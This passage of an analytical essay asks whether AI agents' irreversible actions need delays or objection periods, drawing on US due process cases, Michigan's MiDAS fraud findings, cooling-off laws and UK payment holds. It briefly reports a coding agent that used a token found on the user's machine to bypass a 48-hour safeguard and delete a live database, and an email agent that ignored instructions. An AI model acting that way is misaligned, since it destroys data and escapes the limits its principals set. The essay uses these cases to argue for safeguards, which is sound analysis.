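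The software version of the formula can give too early a release time when people estimate its inputs as they go. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, applied it to a record of 397 software faults and updated the estimates as more faults appeared. Releasing the software when the formula first indicated it would have cost about 21% more than releasing at the best possible time. Waiting longer brought the extra cost below 1%. This result comes from one data set and assumes that a fault costs 150 times as much to fix after release as before, which makes early release look expensive. Still, it is a reason not to shorten a holding period as soon as the first estimates look good.

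A company can improve its estimates by recording which objections led it to cancel an action. But these records leave out mistakes that nobody objected to, so few objections could mean either that the agent is reliable or that the notices don't reach people.

### Losses without a price

The model measures the loss in dollars, but the archive might contain the only photographs of someone's child. Sunstein argues that some losses are irreversible in a way that option value doesn't capture, because what is lost is unique and money can't replace it. He adds that this doesn't make such things infinitely valuable. People make trade-offs involving them all the time. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children but not others.

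The formula is still of some use here because it gives a threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, a hold is worthwhile whenever the loss that redress can't make good exceeds *dτ*/*e*, or $500. Nobody has to put a price on the photographs to decide that losing them is worse than losing $500. The threshold is less helpful when delay also threatens something without a price, such as someone's health. It also doesn't address the view that people have a right to be asked before others destroy something of theirs, whatever it is worth.

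### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can also cause permanent harm. Suppose an agent wants to shut down a server because an intruder is copying customer data from it. The shutdown may destroy unsaved work, but if the agent waits six days for objections, the intruder will have copied the data. Sunstein makes the same point about environmental protection, where any choice may cause irreversible losses. He cites court decisions that refused to block the use of a logging road when blocking it would have kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

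The model can include the risk of a permanent loss from waiting in the daily cost of delay. If each day of waiting brings a 1% chance of a permanent $10,000 loss, the daily cost rises from $5 to $105. The best hold is then zero, even though the action itself has a 2% chance of causing an equally large loss. An action's irreversibility therefore does not by itself justify delaying it.

In the model, every day of delay is also equally harmful. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity. For example, holding a grant application for six days when it is due tomorrow amounts to cancelling it. In such cases, the hold has to end before the deadline, and someone has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody has responded by then.

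Adding up everyone's costs also doesn't show who bears them. Sunstein warns that the cost of keeping options open may fall mainly on those who can least afford it. If a benefits agency holds every payment for six days to catch errors, it may save public money, but a claimant with no savings could miss her rent.

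## When does the law require a hearing before the act?

Courts have long had to decide when a government must give a person a hearing before acting against her, a question that weighing the drawbacks of delay does not settle. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. Due process normally involves notice and some kind of hearing. In most of the leading cases, the government already offered a remedy afterward, so the two sides argued about when the hearing had to take place.

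### Welfare and disability benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. If a caseworker and a supervisor both concluded that someone no longer qualified, the city sent a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could submit a written statement. If the official agreed with the decision, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing only after that, before an independent state officer, with a chance to testify and question witnesses. Anyone who won the hearing received all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

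The Court held that the hearing had to come before the welfare payments stopped. People who qualify for welfare have almost nothing else, so stopping it during a dispute may deprive a recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits." The missed payments could in principle be repaid later, but that would not feed the recipient in the meantime. The Court added that someone who has to spend each day finding food is badly placed to fight a welfare office.

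The earlier hearing could be less formal than a trial, but recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and give reasons. The Court thought seven days' notice was generally acceptable. It also noted that a state could hold just one hearing if it kept paying until the full hearing took place.

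Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, many of whom would have no property from which it could recover the money. The majority accepted that the money would probably be lost. Since a mistake could cause a permanent loss whether the hearing came before or after payments stopped, the Court had to choose who should bear the risk. It chose the government because a destitute person had much more at stake.

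Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped after July.

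The Court weighed three factors: what the person stands to lose, how much another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so someone who lost them by mistake might have savings or a spouse's income, and could apply for welfare if not. Doctors' written reports decided most cases, so a personal appearance would add less than it did in a welfare dispute. The government would also pay everything it owed if Eldridge won. The Court held that a full hearing could wait until after benefits stopped, though it acknowledged that a final decision came more than a year later.

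The reversal rates before the Court ranged from 3.3% of all the agency's decisions to 58.6% of those appealed. The Court gave neither figure much weight as a measure of the agency's mistakes, partly because people could submit new medical evidence on appeal. A reversal might therefore reflect evidence that the agency had never seen.

Back pay could not make up for everything that happened while Eldridge waited. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The majority focused on what usually happens to people who lose disability benefits, but Eldridge's own loss was closer to those in *Goldberg*.

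In *Mathews*, the agency told Eldridge what it planned to do and why, offered him access to the evidence and invited a reply before it acted. Only the full hearing came later. The case is often used as a precedent for acting first and holding the hearing later, but a customer whose records an AI agent deletes overnight has had no notice, explanation, access to the evidence or chance to reply.

### Losses that nobody could predict

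The state doesn't have to hold a hearing before a loss it can't predict, if the owner can seek compensation afterward. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), reproduced by FindLaw, a Nebraska prisoner ordered hobby materials worth $23.50 by mail. Two workers at the prison's hobby center signed for the packages while he was in segregation, and the packages then went missing. The Supreme Court held that a claim against the state for their value was all the process he was due. The loss resulted from a "random and unauthorized act" that broke the prison's own rules, so the state couldn't have known when to hold a hearing. In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), the Court applied the same reasoning to a guard who had allegedly destroyed a prisoner's belongings out of malice.

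Justice Harry Blackmun joined the *Parratt* decision but wanted to keep it narrow. He thought a state must set up procedures to control its officials' intentional acts when it can. Nine years later, he wrote the majority opinion in a case that tested this limit.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) concerned Darrell Burch, who was found wandering along a Florida highway, apparently hurt and disoriented. At a mental health center, he was hallucinating and believed he was in heaven. Staff there, and later at a state hospital, gave him forms requesting voluntary admission, and he signed them. He stayed at the hospital for about five months without a hearing. Florida had an involuntary commitment procedure with notice, a lawyer and a judge, but the staff did not use it because Burch had apparently agreed to be there.

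The hospital staff, relying on *Parratt*, argued that Florida law already prohibited voluntary admission of people who couldn't consent, so any violation was unauthorized and Burch's remedy was to sue for damages. The Court disagreed, five to four, for three reasons. First, the mistake was predictable, since some people who need psychiatric care won't understand the admission forms, and it would happen at a known moment, when staff gave patients the forms. Second, a hearing beforehand was possible, because Florida already had a procedure for one. Third, the state had given these employees the power to admit patients and the duty to protect them, so it could not treat the employees' use of that power as a random act.

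The Court also noted that Burch could not be expected to object. Someone who signs a form without understanding it won't ask for the hearing he is missing, so only the staff could notice the problem. A procedure that begins when the affected person complains would not have helped him.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the four dissenters. Burch had accused the staff of knowingly or recklessly ignoring the rules, and she doubted that more rules would restrain people who ignored the existing ones. She thought the majority had confused honest mistakes in routine cases, which procedures can reduce, with deliberate violations, which they may not. The Court decided only that Burch's lawsuit could proceed, so it never determined whether the staff had made an honest mistake or broken the rules deliberately.

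### A short hearing before and a full one after

A hearing beforehand can be brief if a thorough one follows. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two dismissals. James Loudermill, a security guard, had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months after hiring him, the board discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty. He had believed the offense was a misdemeanor, but nobody asked him about it before dismissing him. A referee recommended reinstating him, but the civil service commission upheld the dismissal about nine months after he appealed. The other employee, bus mechanic Richard Donnelly, lost his job after failing an eye test, and a civil service commission reinstated him without back pay.

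Before a dismissal, the Court required notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence, and a chance to answer in person or in writing. The employer only had to check that it had reasonable grounds to believe the charges and to act on them. A full hearing could follow the dismissal.

The Court required this first step partly because it can change the decision even when nobody disputes the facts. An employer entitled to dismiss someone for a mistake may decide not to after hearing why he made it, but it is much less likely to be persuaded once he has gone. Similarly, a company entitled to delete a former customer's records may be willing to keep them for another week if she explains that she needs them.

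The Court wrote that if an employee seemed dangerous, the employer could suspend him with pay, which deals with the danger without making the dismissal final. Soft deletion similarly takes data out of use while keeping it recoverable.

Justice Thurgood Marshall thought employees who disputed the evidence needed a fuller hearing before their wages stopped, including a chance to question witnesses. He pointed out that someone without wages may lose a home or interrupt a child's education, and that Donnelly never got his missing pay. He also worried that stopping wages before the case ends removes the employer's financial reason to decide quickly, leaving only the employee to suffer from a delay.

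### Emergencies and secrecy

A government doesn't always have to hold a hearing before it acts. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered rotten and intended to destroy. The company refused, and the city shut down its whole business until it complied. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's power to destroy unfit food without a hearing, because such food could sicken or kill people if someone sold it before a hearing took place. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit. The Court did not extend this exception to closing the rest of the business, which it called arbitrary.

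The company had argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The city could have arranged a hearing in that time. The Court still left legislators largely free to decide whether owners should receive notice. This is the weakest part of the decision as a guide for AI agents, because a suspicious file's danger doesn't justify deleting it if the agent can safely quarantine it instead.

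The company also argued that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence that it was good. Putting the burden of proof on the officials partly answers this, since they lose if they can't show that the food was unfit. They could also have kept a sample. The same burden of proof would give an agent's principal a reason to save a copy, or at least a detailed record, before an urgent deletion.

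Governments also act without notice when a warning would defeat the purpose. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht in a drug case without first notifying its owner, because someone who was warned could have moved or hidden it. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), which involved similar suspicions, the Court generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized real estate, because real estate can't be moved or hidden.

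The need for surprise ends once the property is secure. A bank's agent that suspects a fraudulent transfer may have good reason to freeze the money without warning the account holder, who might otherwise withdraw it. After the freeze, the agent can notify her and wait for an answer before anyone sends the money elsewhere.

### Challenges that stop the act

A right to an early hearing is of little use if the government can act before the judge rules. The European Court of Human Rights has developed a stricter rule for some deportations, under which filing a challenge automatically suspends the deportation.

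In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), Belgian police asked a family of Slovak Roma, whose asylum claims had failed, to come to the station to complete their files. The police detained them, and Belgium flew them to Slovakia a few days later. The family could have asked Belgium's highest administrative court to suspend the deportation, but filing the request would not have stopped it. Belgium replied that officials usually waited for a ruling in urgent cases. The European Court held that this practice was not a sufficient guarantee, and that an effective remedy had to be able to prevent measures that violate rights and have potentially irreversible effects.

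In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), border officials at a Paris airport refused to admit an Eritrean journalist as an asylum seeker. He could apply to a judge for an urgent ruling, but France could legally deport him before the judge gave one. The European Court of Human Rights held that someone with substantial grounds for fearing torture or other ill-treatment must have a remedy that automatically suspends removal. France changed its law later that year to give asylum seekers refused at the border 48 hours to bring a challenge that would suspend their removal.

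The rule makes suspension automatic because a judge needs time even to decide whether it is justified, and may wrongly refuse it. As a result, weak challenges also cause delay. A short filing deadline and a quick ruling can limit that delay, but the deadline has to leave people enough time to file. The European Court did not require automatic suspension in *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), which concerned family life rather than torture. It still found a violation, because France had deported the man less than an hour after he filed his challenge, before any judge could examine it.

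The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025). The administration was using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang, and had sent some to a prison in El Salvador. Detainees in Texas received notices about 24 hours before their planned removal, with no information on how to contest it. The Court held that this was inadequate. It gave particular weight to the government's position in another case that it could not bring back a man it had mistakenly sent to the same prison. The Court left the exact notice requirements to a lower court. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented, arguing in part that the Court had no authority to intervene at that stage.

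In *Goldberg*, seven days' notice was enough for someone who could visit a welfare office. A detainee has to find a lawyer from inside a detention center and get a petition to a federal court, possibly in a second language. A company setting a holding period for an agent's actions also has to consider what the affected party must do before the period ends. They may only need a minute to click a link, but searching old files to prove that an archive matters may take weeks.

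### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect benefit fraud. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that it also searched six years of earlier claims, some dating back to 2007. MiDAS was an automated decision system, not an AI agent in the current sense, but its findings led directly to financial penalties and seizures.

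In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, people accused of fraud through the system alleged that the agency posted questionnaires to their online benefit accounts and gave them ten days to respond. They said many of them had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked those accounts, and that the system treated anyone who didn't answer as having committed fraud. The state later admitted that nobody had checked the system's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

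People could appeal, but the deadline often passed before they knew about the accusation. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time. The people who sued said that the state had wrongly seized paychecks, tax refunds and other assets, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Some therefore learned of the accusation only when money went missing.

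Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes the most widely reported error rate, 93%, to an initial state review and counts more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. But 93% of 50,000 would be 46,500 false accusations, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a total of about 40,000. The totals differ because the 93% applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet. On appeal, the agency's fraud findings were upheld only 8% of the time, which gives a similar error rate of 92%. That rate could overstate the problem, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. Even so, tens of thousands of false accusations in under two years would be hard to describe as random accidents.

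The lawsuits took much longer than the seizures. In 2017, Michigan settled a federal case brought by a union, a legal aid center and several of the accused, and a lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state argued the plaintiffs could not claim damages for the violation of their rights, and lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval about 15 months later.

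Not everyone wrongly accused could share in the settlement. According to the AI Incident Database, it covered only people whose assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015. The plaintiffs had sued that September, and state law gave people only six months after such a loss to bring a claim. Because the notices were inadequate, some people hadn't heard of the accusation and missed both the chance to prevent the seizure and, later, the deadline for compensation.

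*Parratt* offers the agency little protection because the seizures resulted from its ordinary procedure, not from an employee breaking the rules. They happened at a step its software recorded, and the agency could have waited for someone to check each finding before taking any money. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court allowed due process claims against agency officials to continue. The officials' position would have been no stronger if MiDAS had been an AI agent with access to bank and tax systems.

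### Do the cases carry over to AI agents?

These cases still bind a government agency that gives an AI agent power over people's benefits or property, so the agency can't avoid a hearing by having software carry out the decision. Most AI agents work for private parties, so the cases apply to them at most by analogy.

The PocketOS deletion resembles *Zinermon* in several ways. A mistake by a coding agent is foreseeable, and a destructive one takes effect at an identifiable step, when the agent sends the delete command. The agent's route also bypassed an existing safeguard, Railway's 48-hour delay, much as the hospital staff bypassed Florida's hearing procedure.

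Florida did not want its staff to admit people who couldn't consent, but the majority in *Zinermon* looked at the power the state had given its employees, not only at what state law allowed them to do with it. On the same reasoning, a principal that gives an agent broad credentials can't treat every harmful use of them as unforeseeable, and PocketOS couldn't show that the deletion was random and unauthorized just by saying it never wanted the agent to delete live data. This argument is weaker if the agent broke into another system to get the credentials, or found a token that its principal didn't know it could reach. The PocketOS agent had found its token on the user's machine, so it is open to dispute how far the company had delegated the power to delete.

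O'Connor's objection is serious for agents because they sometimes ignore instructions, as Summer Yue's email agent did, and another instruction might not have helped her. But O'Connor was writing about safeguards that hospital staff would have to apply themselves. An email service that blocks deletions until a second system confirms the owner's approval doesn't depend in the same way on the agent following instructions.

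A prior hearing also requires knowing whom to notify. The welfare office knew whose payments it was about to stop, and the hospital was dealing with Burch in person. When an agent cancels a customer's account or charges a card, the principal can also find out who will be affected. A prior hearing is much harder to arrange when the harm is a side effect. PocketOS could have received a warning about its own database, but Railway might have had no way to contact the rental companies' customers whose bookings were in it. Their situation is closer to *Parratt*, even though the moment of deletion was just as predictable. A delay or a surviving copy could protect them without anyone having to identify them first.

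In the Chicago case, the inspectors could act before a hearing because waiting might make people ill. An agent that cuts off an intruder who is copying customer data has a similar reason to act first. An agent that deletes old files to save money does not, because being able to finish in a second doesn't make the deletion an emergency.

The largest gap in the analogy is that the Constitution's due process clauses restrain governments and generally don't apply to private companies. The Supreme Court reached different results in two cases where customers stood to lose their electricity, one involving a public utility and the other a private company. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), it held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and give them a chance to do so before cutting off service. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), it rejected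 the constitutional claim of a woman whose privately owned power company had disconnected her without notice or a hearing. The Court held that the company's state license and heavy regulation did not make the disconnection an act of the state.

Constitutional due process generally does not restrict private companies, even when the loss is permanent. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), a warehouse threatened to sell an evicted woman's belongings to recover its storage charges, as New York law allowed. The Supreme Court held that she had no due process claim because a private company was conducting the sale. A customer would face the same obstacle if a private company's AI agent were about to delete the only copy of her records. Any right to object beforehand would have to come from a contract or a statute, such as a data-protection law that covers the agent's action.

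## Do waiting periods and cooling-off rights prevent regretted choices?

Constitutional due process rarely restrains private companies, but legislatures have passed many laws that slow down private choices. A waiting period delays an act, such as the handover of a handgun. A withdrawal right lets a buyer cancel after agreeing to a purchase. An objection period gives other people time to oppose a plan, such as a marriage or a merger. For an AI agent, a waiting or objection period would delay the action itself, while a withdrawal right would let the action go ahead but delay when it becomes final.

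| Device and example | When the clock starts | Who can waive or shorten it | Who can stop the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period: handguns in some US states | When the buyer begins the purchase | Usually nobody, though some states exempt certain buyers | The buyer, or police who find a legal bar |
| Withdrawal right: EU distance sales, 14 days | At delivery for goods, at agreement for services | The consumer, by asking for immediate supply of some services and downloads | The consumer |
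| Withdrawal right: US doorstep sales, three business days | At the sale | The buyer, in an emergency | The buyer |
| Objection period: civil marriage in England and Wales, 28 days | When the couple give notice | The authorities, for good reason | Anyone who knows of a legal obstacle |
| Objection period: large US mergers, usually 30 days | When the companies have filed | The antitrust agencies | A court, at an agency's request |

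### How the delays work

A handgun buyer subject to a waiting period pays or applies, and the dealer keeps the gun until the wait ends. As of January 2024, waits in US states ranged from 3 to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. Oregon's assisted-dying law requires a patient to make two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. Since 2020, patients whom doctors expect to die within that time have been able to skip the wait.

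The US rule for doorstep sales lets buyers cancel until midnight on the third business day. A buyer who needs emergency repairs can waive this right in a signed, handwritten statement. The rule's supporters worried about high-pressure selling in the home, where a customer can't end the pitch by leaving. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces such laws to a British statute of 1964.

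Congress nearly chose a waiting period for loans secured on a borrower's home. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the deal. As Sovern recounts, negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel within three business days afterward, without explaining why. The three days start at the deal or when the lender has made all the required disclosures, whichever is later. Lenders generally can't release the money, and contractors can't start work, until the three days are over, so the borrower can cancel while it is still easy to do so.

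Objection periods depend on telling people outside the agreement about it. Before a Church of England wedding, a minister usually reads the banns aloud on three Sundays, giving the couple's names and asking whether anyone knows of a legal reason why they may not marry. A couple planning a civil wedding give notice at a register office, which displays it publicly. Anyone can then lodge a formal objection, called a caveat, and the registrar can't authorize the marriage until she has looked into it. The objection has to concern a legal obstacle, such as an existing marriage, and someone who objects frivolously may have to pay costs and damages.

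Merger law relies on specialist agencies to raise objections. Congress made companies notify the antitrust agencies of large mergers in advance because courts had found it very hard to separate companies that had already combined. The agencies can extend the waiting period before a merger by demanding more documents. The filings are confidential, however, so a customer who would face higher prices may hear of the merger only from the news, and she can't extend the waiting period herself. The European Commission publishes a notice of each merger it reviews and invites comments.

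### When there is nothing left to return

A withdrawal right works well for goods the buyer can send back, such as a kettle, but she can't return a translation she has read or a film she has watched. Under EU law, the right to withdraw from a paid service therefore ends once the trader has fully performed it, provided that the consumer agreed to an early start and acknowledged that she would lose the right. If she withdraws partway through, she pays for what she has received. For downloads and streaming, the right ends as soon as supply begins, under the same conditions.

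EU law also excludes hotel rooms, rental cars and event tickets for particular dates from the right to withdraw, because a trader who has held a room may not be able to fill it after a cancellation. Many of the purchases people might leave to an AI travel agent have therefore never carried that right.

A shopping agent can also end the consumer's 14-day cooling-off right before the consumer knows about the purchase. If the agent ticks a box asking for immediate access to a download, the right may end almost at once. It is unsettled whether a tick by software counts as the consumer's own express consent. Leaving the box empty would preserve the right, but the seller might then make the consumer wait for the download.

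### Handgun delays and deaths

Some of the strongest evidence that a short delay can prevent serious harm comes from handguns. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change in US state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They thought that a wait might outlast a buyer's anger or despair, close the window in which he could use the gun, or deter someone with only a temporary motive from buying one. Their main model was

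*r*ₛₜ = *α*ₛ + *λ*ₜ + *βW*ₛₜ + *γB*ₛₜ + *δ′X*ₛₜ + *ε*ₛₜ.

Here *r* is the natural logarithm of the homicide or suicide rate in state *s* and year *t*. *W* is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if not, and *B* does the same for background checks. The *α* terms account for lasting differences between states, and the *λ* terms account for changes that affected every state in a given year. *X* covers factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *β* measures how the death rate changed in states that adopted or dropped a waiting period, compared with the other states. A value of about −0.19 corresponds to a 17% fall.

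Waiting periods for guns were associated with about 36 fewer gun homicides a year in an average state. Other homicides didn't change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun don't seem to have killed by other means instead.

States might adopt waiting periods just as something else is reducing violence. To address this, Luca and colleagues also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. The estimate was again 17%. Because Congress imposed the wait, local crime trends are a less likely explanation. But the Act also introduced background checks, so it is harder to attribute the estimated effect to the delay alone, even though the model includes a separate term for checks.

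Studies also link waiting periods to fewer gun suicides, but this evidence is less stable. Luca and colleagues found 7 to 11% fewer gun suicides over the full period, but the result weakened when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, which studies Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. Edwards and colleagues, in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), found 2 to 5% fewer gun suicides but no significant effect on homicides, and *Trends and Disparities* describes the evidence on homicide as limited. The 17% figure for homicide is therefore less certain than the agreement between two analyses might suggest.

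A waiting period for gun purchases could prevent suicides because a crisis may pass during the wait, and because other methods are less lethal if people turn to them. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, compared with 53% of those by hanging. The buyer doesn't have to read a notice or file a form for the wait to help.

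### Why so few buyers cancel

Withdrawal rights require more of the person they protect than waiting periods do. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever canceled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of customers did. These are sellers' own estimates, and the businesses that refused to take part may have had different experiences.

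Older surveys gave similar results. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission found nobody who had used the right to cancel a doorstep sale. In another survey, estimates from executives at direct-selling companies implied that customers canceled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Ignorance of the right is only part of the explanation, since 43% of the consumers who answered in 1981 mentioned the three-day right without prompting. Most were also happy with what they had bought. But about 82% didn't receive the item until the three days were over. During those days they could reconsider the price or the salesperson's manner, but they couldn't find out whether the product was any good. Economists have argued that withdrawal rights help with qualities a buyer can't judge before purchase, but a right that expires before delivery does little to help with these.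 The EU avoids this problem by starting the withdrawal period for goods at delivery.

Low use could also mean that the right works. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers may offer better deals because customers can back out. He had doubted this in his earlier article, since a seller who almost never loses a sale has little reason to behave better. Cancellation rates alone can't settle the question, because they could be low whether the right deters bad sales or goes unnoticed.

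Customers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them about the right as well as giving written notice. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that customers never canceled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One contractor avoided the subject for fear of encouraging cancellations. But sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Sovern also found that sellers who mentioned it were more than twice as likely to report cancellation rates above 1%. This comparison is weaker because he counted vague answers such as "very few" as 1 to 5%, and all 11 sellers who gave such answers were in the group that mentioned the right.

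Asking buyers to decide again may prevent more regretted purchases than telling them they have a right to withdraw. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they would have considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. If a buyer does nothing, her purchase stands under an ordinary withdrawal right but lapses under a rule that requires her to confirm it.

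Cooling-off rights are at least cheap. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question on cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. Delays before an act can be a much greater burden on the people who have to wait.

### When the wait is a burden

In Utah, women seeking an abortion had to attend an information visit and then wait 72 hours. Roberts and colleagues, in *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), recruited 500 women at these visits and reached 309 of them three weeks later. By then 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 8% changed their minds because of the wait. The women also described extra costs, difficult arrangements and more time dwelling on a decision they had already made.

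*New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2021) compared Tennessee, which had begun requiring in-person counseling at least 48 hours before an abortion, with states that had not made the same change. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by more than half. A two-day rule can cause a much longer delay if patients have to make a second trip, take another day off work and find another available appointment.

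Waiting periods for assisted dying can prevent patients from carrying out their choice, since some die or lose the capacity to consent before the wait ends. California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022. In 2021 Canada abolished a 10-day wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, but kept a safeguard that normally gives patients a chance to withdraw immediately before the procedure. This check takes almost no time and can catch a last-minute change of mind, but it gives patients no time to reflect. Researchers can't easily measure how many regretted deaths either safeguard prevents, because they can't ask people who have died whether they would have chosen differently.

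These cases differ from handgun purchases because many patients have thought about the decision for a long time before they make the formal request, which is when the legal waiting period starts. A fixed delay adds little reflection for them, though it might help someone acting on impulse.

### Britain's power to hold suspicious payments

Britain has a more selective delay, aimed at scams in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Banks previously had to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has allowed them up to 72 hours more to investigate and "break the criminal spell," as a minister put it in Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*.

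The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how a bank can delay a payment over suspected fraud. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank can hold it only if, by the end of Tuesday, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than her. The payment being unusual isn't enough. By the same deadline, the bank must normally tell her about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her. It can hold the payment until the end of Friday at the latest, and only to contact her or others who can help it decide. Once it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must make the payment immediately.

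The money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but she can't spend it. If the delay causes a late fee on her credit card, the bank must cover it, even if its suspicion was reasonable. It doesn't have to compensate her for missing a good investment. The delay may also harm the person waiting for the money. Some respondents to the regulator's consultation pointed out that a shop might assume the sale had been cancelled and not release the goods, and then receive the payment days later.

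Nobody has published a clear estimate of how much fraud the new power to delay payments prevents. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) focused on the requirement that banks reimburse victims, which began three weeks before the delay power. The value of scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023. The evaluation credited this partly to reimbursement and did not estimate the effect of delays separately.

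Seers, writing for Reuters, reports that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to the trade body UK Finance. This seems to contradict the fall, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when it happened. Victims of investment scams may take months to realize they were scammed, so many of the 2025 claims probably concerned payments made before either policy began.

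Eight payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses since 2023. New or changed delays were more common among firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme (6 of 12) than among members (2 of 11). The non-members had the most new liability, so the difference fits the earlier model's prediction that whoever pays for mistakes has more reason to wait. But the numbers are small and depend on how Frontier Economics classified the firms' written answers.

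The firms supplied no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had delayed. Britain's financial ombudsman reported few complaints about delays, but one firm worried about holding up companies' payrolls. Another said it had held more payments at first, then became quicker at resolving them and stopped fewer legitimate ones. Some firms set up specialist teams to talk customers through a suspected scam. Without that conversation, a customer who trusts the scammer might wait four days and then send the money.

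### What agents can borrow from these rules

If an agent waits an hour and nothing else changes, it will probably take the same step for the same reasons. But its principal may have given the order in anger and could calm down in that time. If an employee tells her agent at midnight to send a furious resignation letter, a hold until morning could help her in much the same way that a waiting period for buying a handgun helps someone in a crisis. A hold would do little for a manager who calmly approved a routine deletion based on false assumptions.

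The manager needs new information, which the doorstep buyers also lacked. A notice that an agent will delete 4,000 files on Friday gives her time to change her mind but little reason to. A list showing that 12 of the files have no other copy might give her a reason. Soft deletion would also give a colleague who needs one of those files a chance to notice it is missing while it can still be restored. For a deletion that can wait, Harrison's results suggest letting the order lapse unless the manager confirms it.

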